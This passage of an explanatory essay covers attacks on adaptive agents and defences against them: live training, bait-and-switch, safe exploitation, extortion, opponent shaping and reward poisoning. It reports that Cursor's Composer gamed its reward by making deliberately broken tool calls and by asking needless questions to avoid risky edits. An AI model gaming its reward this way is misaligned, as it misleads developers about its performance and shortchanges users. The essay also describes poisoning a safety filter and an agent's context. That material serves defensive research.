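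Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These improvements are useful for a popular product, but far smaller than the exploited runner would have needed to recover.

The system adapts within hours but needs a lot of data, so it is fast in only one of the two senses distinguished earlier. At a billion tokens per cycle, the low end of "billions", Composer would process about 56,000 tokens per second for five hours. Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward is noisy, so progress requires large batches. A company with a thousandth of Cursor's traffic would need about seven months to collect the same amount of data.

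Live training would be least effective against rare exploits. If a typical interaction used 10,000 tokens, a billion tokens would contain 100,000 interactions. An attack that occurred once in 100,000 interactions would contribute one example, and the other 99,999 would largely determine how the weights changed. Sangfor's system solves this problem by turning 30 examples into thousands, and OpenAI's by training on the attacks that succeed. A provider using live training as a defence would have to give attacks similar priority.

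Users' reactions are also a poor signal of an attack. A user who jailbreaks a model is pleased with the result, so ordinary feedback would reward the failure. The victim of a prompt injection has reason to complain, but may not notice the harm until long after the model has received its reward. Composer usually got feedback within an hour, but Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents work for longer without supervision.

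### How Composer gamed its reward

Live training can also create new faults, and Jackson and colleagues found two. This happens because a model will learn any behaviour that raises its reward, even if its designers did not intend it.

Cursor's Composer model uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, since such examples seemed useless. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training penalized failures with valid calls, making similar attempts less likely, but a broken call avoided the penalty because the example was discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

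The other fault was harder to see because it involved asking users to clarify their requests, which is the right thing to do when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward did not discourage it from asking more than necessary. The share of responses containing edits began to fall, and would have fallen steeply if staff monitoring it had not noticed and changed the reward.

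An agent trained to resist attacks has a similar shortcut if it can earn its reward by abandoning the user's task. In both cases, the agent would seem to improve if developers measured only failures, even as it became less useful. Checks before release might also miss the problem. For example, a coding benchmark with clear instructions would give the agent little reason to ask unnecessary questions, so the fault might appear only with real users.

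Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people with work to finish will complain. This protection depends on users wanting the model to succeed, which attackers don't.

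## How an opponent can exploit the adaptation

An agent that changes its play in response to an opponent gives that opponent some control over the change. The opponent can use a bait-and-switch, behaving one way until the agent has learned a response and then switching to whatever beats that response.

### Three players and two baits

Suppose three players each play 40 games of rock-paper-scissors, in which a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The fast learner plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last move. The slow learner plays the move that beats its opponent's most frequent move so far, and keeps its current choice if several moves are tied for most frequent. Both learners choose their first move at random. The fixed player chooses among the three moves at random in every game, with equal probability.

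One attacker plays rock 20 times, then scissors 20 times. Another rotates through rock, scissors and paper. The table gives each player's expected score.

| Player | 20 games against rock | Next 20 against scissors | Total | 40 games against the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | +19 | +18 | +37 | −39 |
| Slow learner | +19 | −20 | −1 | 0 |
| Fixed random player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the first attacker switches, the fast learner loses one game and then adjusts. The slow learner loses all 20, because rock is still the most frequent move in its record. But the rotation beats the fast learner in every game after the first, because each move beats the learner's reply to the previous one. The slow learner breaks even against the rotation, but an attacker who kept the same record could also predict its moves and win every game after the first.

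The attacker loses 19 points on the bait, so at equal stakes it gains only one point overall from the slow learner. It gains much more if it can choose when the stakes rise. If the last 20 games were worth 5 points each, the slow learner would finish 81 points down. A fraudster who makes many small honest payments before a large false one relies on the same difference in stakes.

The fixed random player cannot be baited, but it never profits from an opponent's mistakes. Random play is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors. Nobody knows an equilibrium strategy for Go or robot soccer, so a losing agent in those games cannot fall back on one.

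### Trusting a model only partly

An agent can respond to a habit without relying on it completely. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a method called the restricted Nash response. The agent has a model of its opponent, σ_fix. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. It then chooses the strategy

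$$\sigma = \arg\max_{\sigma}\left[\,p\,u(\sigma, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\,\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')\right],$$

where u is the agent's expected result. Setting p to 0 gives equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that for any p above 0, no strategy with the same exploitability or less does better against the model.

Suppose the model is a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Solving the formula gives three possible responses.

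| Trust in the model, p | Response | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle response achieves two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where giving up a little profit greatly reduced exploitability. They built full and restricted best responses to several poker programs, then played each response against its target and seven other programs. The table gives results for three of the targets, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

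| Target program | Best response: against target / worst other result | Restricted response: against target / worst other result | Near-equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −231 | 85 / −23 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −701 | 582 / −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −557 | 293 / −29 | 41 |

The full best responses won heavily against their targets but lost heavily to other opponents. They were also sensitive to small changes in the target. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their designers had run the same calculation, yet the best response to S1399 won 30% less from S1239 than the best response to S1239 did. With restricted responses, the difference was about 5%. An agent facing variants of an exploit would benefit from using a restricted response, because it relies on weaknesses that similar opponents share.

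The method is too slow to use after the first few losses. Johanson and colleagues typically observed five million hands to build a model, and the calculation then took up to a day. But a developer can prepare the responses in advance. In 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar opponents, a program that chose among four restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, while one that chose among four full best responses did poorly.

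### Gifts

A restricted response still risks some loss if the opponent abandons the modelled habit. According to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that an agent could not exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, which is the average result that equilibrium play guarantees. They disproved the conjecture in 2015.

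Safe exploitation is possible when the agent has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. Such an opponent loses more than it has to, even if the agent plays safely. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this extra loss a gift, and the agent can safely risk as much as it has received in gifts.

The agent keeps a running total k of these gifts, starting at 0. If it uses strategy σ_t in game t and the opponent makes move a_t, the total changes to

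$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v,$$

where v is the value of the game. In each game, the agent may use any strategy whose exploitability is at most k_t. The worst possible reply therefore costs no more than the gifts already received, and k never falls below zero. Adding up T games gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\sigma_t, a_t) = Tv + k_{T+1} \ge Tv,$$

so the agent's expected total is at least what equilibrium play would have guaranteed. In poker, where a player's strategy also covers cards it did not hold, the algorithm assumes the least generous strategy that fits the opponent's observed play.

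In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random averages zero against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. Random play therefore earns no expected surplus to risk, so no deviation from it is completely safe. Suppose the game had a fourth move, "pass", that lost to the other three. An opponent who passed once against a random player would give away a full point, which the player could then risk by playing paper in the next game. If the opponent played scissors, the total would return to zero and the player would go back to random play. If the opponent played rock, the total would rise to 2.

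The total does not count lucky wins, because it uses the average result of the agent's strategy instead of the actual result. A random player who is five points ahead in the ordinary game has been lucky, and was equally likely to be five points behind. If it gambled away its lead whenever it had one, it would have no gains to offset its losses and would lose on average.

These algorithms require an exact equilibrium, which is not available in large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the game's value with the worst result the agent's existing strategy could get, so the agent never risks doing worse than that. This guarantee is useful for a strong poker strategy, but it protects very little for the version of KataGo that lost 97.3% of its games to the ring attack, because KataGo's worst case was already close to total defeat. Nobody can calculate that worst case exactly in Go either.

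Newer methods face the same limit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a response based on the opponent's observed habits, then calculates that response's exact worst-case result in the full game before using it, so the method only works in games small enough to solve. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea of partial trust to games with more than two players or where the players' interests aren't strictly opposed, but the agent needs a model of each opponent.

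### A limited budget for deviation

SafeAdapt-Poker, Hu and colleagues' system, uses a frozen reference policy and limits how far the agent may depart from it. At each decision, the agent can shift its action probabilities to exploit the opponent. The system measures each shift by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy and deducts it from a fixed budget for the session. Before using any of the budget, the system estimates the risk that the shift will lose money and how useful that part of the budget might be later.

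When the detector finds that the opponent's recent actions differ too much from its long-run habits, the agent returns to the reference policy and refreshes its short-term record. The system never refills the budget, so the opponent cannot renew it by repeating the bait.

If the deviations add up to at most B, and the session's result must lie between −U and U, Hu and colleagues prove that

$$|J_{\text{adaptive}} - J_{\text{reference}}| \le U\sqrt{2B}.$$

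A tight limit on the harm that adaptation can do also limits how much it can repair. With B = 0.04, one of the tested budgets, adaptation can change the expected result by at most 28% of U in either direction. If the reference policy wins only 2.7% of its games, as KataGo did against the ring attack, no adaptation within this budget could raise its win rate above about 17%.

Hu and colleagues tested the system in Leduc, the six-card poker game used to test StratFormer, against opponents that changed style partway through a session. The table gives the average number of hands each method took to recover.

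| Method | Bait-and-switch | Sudden change from cautious to loose play | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 11.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| OX-Search | 22.5 | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| StratFormer | 27.4 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Counting the opponent's actions | 41.7 | 29.4 | 24.1 |

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) introduces OX-Search and requires that adapting leave an agent no more exploitable than if it had not adapted. Bait-and-switch was the hardest change for every method.

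Both safeguards mattered. In the main test, SafeAdapt-Poker took 24.9 hands to recover without the detector, compared with 8.9 with it. With an unlimited budget instead of the largest limited one, the agent gained 38% more against weak opponents but lost nearly five times as much to the most damaging opponent.

### What a small poker game can show

Leduc has only 936 distinct situations in which a player may have to act, according to Caen and colleagues, so researchers can calculate exactly how exploitable each strategy is. Adapting made agents more exploitable. The frozen reference policy had an exploitability of 0.016, while SafeAdapt-Poker, the least exploitable adaptive method, had 0.026.

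That calculation doesn't measure the danger of a bait-and-switch. Hu and colleagues held the agent's memory and remaining budget constant while calculating the best reply, so the figure describes an opponent who exploits a single hand. An opponent who spent many hands shaping the agent's memory might do more damage. They also fixed the time of each switch in advance, and did not train an adversary to change slowly enough to avoid the detector or to trigger it on purpose.

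Recovery here also means only doing better than the reference policy, which was safe to return to because it was close to equilibrium. The runner in You Shall Not Pass would return to the policy that falls over when its opponent lies down. If the runner used such a detector, an attacker could change style to trigger the return, then lie down again.

In a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em, the system won 42.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand more than the reference policy, but did 9.6 thousandths worse against the most damaging opponent. This is evidence that the method can work in a larger game, although nobody could calculate the system's exact exploitability there.

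### Extorting a learner

An agent that adapts through memory is vulnerable for the same reason as a frozen policy, because the rule it uses to choose actions never changes. The rule's inputs are the current state s and the context C, the record of what has happened so far. An attacker who treats the pair (s, C) as the state again faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed target. The problem is larger than before because the attacker must plan over many games.

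*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the prisoner's dilemma. A match lasts 100 rounds, and in each round two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

The researchers first trained an agent against randomly generated strategies. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent learned to recognise a strategy and find a good response within the match. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first one, earning a larger share of the reward by getting it to cooperate on unfair terms.

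In a simple example of extortion, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The extorter always defects after the other player defects, and cooperates 40% of the time after the other player cooperates. A learner that always defects averages about 1 point per round, while one that always cooperates averages 1.2, so the learner does better by cooperating. The extorter then averages 3.6. A player that always defected would be immune to this pressure.

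When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. This is encouraging for agents that keep learning and can gain from cooperation. But the effect offers little protection to a deployed agent with fixed weights, and none in a zero-sum game, where no outcome is better for both players.

An opponent can still exploit an agent that adapts by updating its weights. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a language model with about two billion weights to play each other. One copy, the learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its reward was the total from all five, so it could learn how its moves affected the learner's later behaviour.

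In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary learners finished almost even. After training with a shaper, the learner lost nearly every round, with an average score of −0.99, although choosing at random would have guaranteed it an average of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 points and the learner 0.10. Two ordinary learners each earned 1 point by defecting against each other.

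The experiments used one small model and games with two possible actions. The learner saw only the result of the previous round, while the shaper saw a summary of the whole series. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode did not give it the same advantage, so extra information alone does not explain the shaper's advantage. A learner with a longer memory might still be harder to exploit.

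### False rewards and planted examples

An attacker who can alter an agent's records can exploit the agent without beating it in play. The agent relies on recorded rewards to remember how well its actions worked, so changing a reward gives it a false memory. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) studied this attack on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network that adapts through memory, in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*.

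The network chose among five slot machines 500 times. At each step, the attacker had a 40% chance of being able to change the reward the network saw, but the researchers scored the network on the true rewards. A non-adaptive attacker added or subtracted a set amount for each machine. An adaptive attacker chose its changes after reading the record of play.

To build a defence, Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the network alongside a population of attackers. The network learned to identify the best machine from the corrupted records. The table gives the average regret over 500 choices. Choosing at random would produce a regret of about 167. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm for such problems.

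| Agent | No attack | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Trained against non-adaptive attacks | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Trained against adaptive attacks | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |

The defence works well against the kind of attacker it trained with. Training against non-adaptive attacks gave little or no protection against adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attacks helped against both kinds, but raised regret by about three-quarters when there was no attack. The training also requires the best action for each practice task, which a developer may not know for a real agent facing a new exploit.

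Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that attackers can poison a language-model agent's context through the tools and documents it uses. Repair systems have a similar weakness. Sangfor's system, for example, alerts analysts when it finds 30 similar conversations about an unfamiliar subject. An attacker could submit 30 harmless conversations that look dangerous. If software accepted them as a real threat without a human check, it would generate thousands of training examples and might teach the filter to block ordinary customers. Having a person confirm the threat adds about two hours to the repair but makes this attack much harder.

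### The case for freezing the policy

The usual reason for freezing a safety-critical system is that retraining can add faults, even if nobody attacks the training. Cursor's programming model, for example, learned to ask unnecessary questions because this protected its reward. A frozen policy also behaves in use as it did in testing, and no opponent can teach it a bad habit.

Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try, so freezing a policy after testing preserves every weakness the tests missed. Developers can instead freeze the policy only between releases and test each repair as a new version. They can run regression tests to check that the new version still does what the old one did. They can also release it to a few users first and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

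Regression tests are good at finding large, common faults. If the runner's win rate against normal opponents fell by five percentage points, about 600 test games would reveal the drop roughly 80% of the time. At the speed of the robot simulations, those games would take about 15 minutes. Finding rare faults takes far more games. If an agent plays 3,000 games without a particular fault, its developer can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in less than about one game in 1,000. That estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an attacker looks for situations unlike those in the tests.

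A better test would train a new adversary against the repaired agent. But in the nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as the repairs. A developer who waited for this test before every release would spend most of the recovery time on testing. The developer could instead release the repair after the quicker tests and train the new adversary while the repair is in use.

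A staged release has similar limits. If 100 robots each play one game per hour with a repair for ten hours, the developer gets 1,000 results. A repair that made them lose one extra game in 100 would add about 10 losses, which is less than the usual random variation of about 16. The trial would reveal a disastrous repair but would probably miss a slightly harmful one.

Returning to the old version is quick but brings back the exploit, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common the attack is. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against both the adversary and the normal blocker, its win rate rose by about 77 percentage points against the adversary and fell by 9 against the blocker. With this training, the runner wins more games overall than the old version only if it faces the adversary in more than about one game in ten.

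A developer could keep both the original and the repaired policy, and use the repaired one only against suspicious opponents. Both can be fully tested before release, so the agent can adapt without using an untested policy. The developer still has to test the switching rule against opponents who try to manipulate it. Testing is easier with two stored policies than with an agent that learns through memory, because that agent's behaviour can change with every new record.

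Freezing the policy is still the better choice when one failure could kill someone and the operator can safely stop the system until a new version has passed every test. If the agent must keep working during an attack, its frozen policy may keep losing until the tests are finished.
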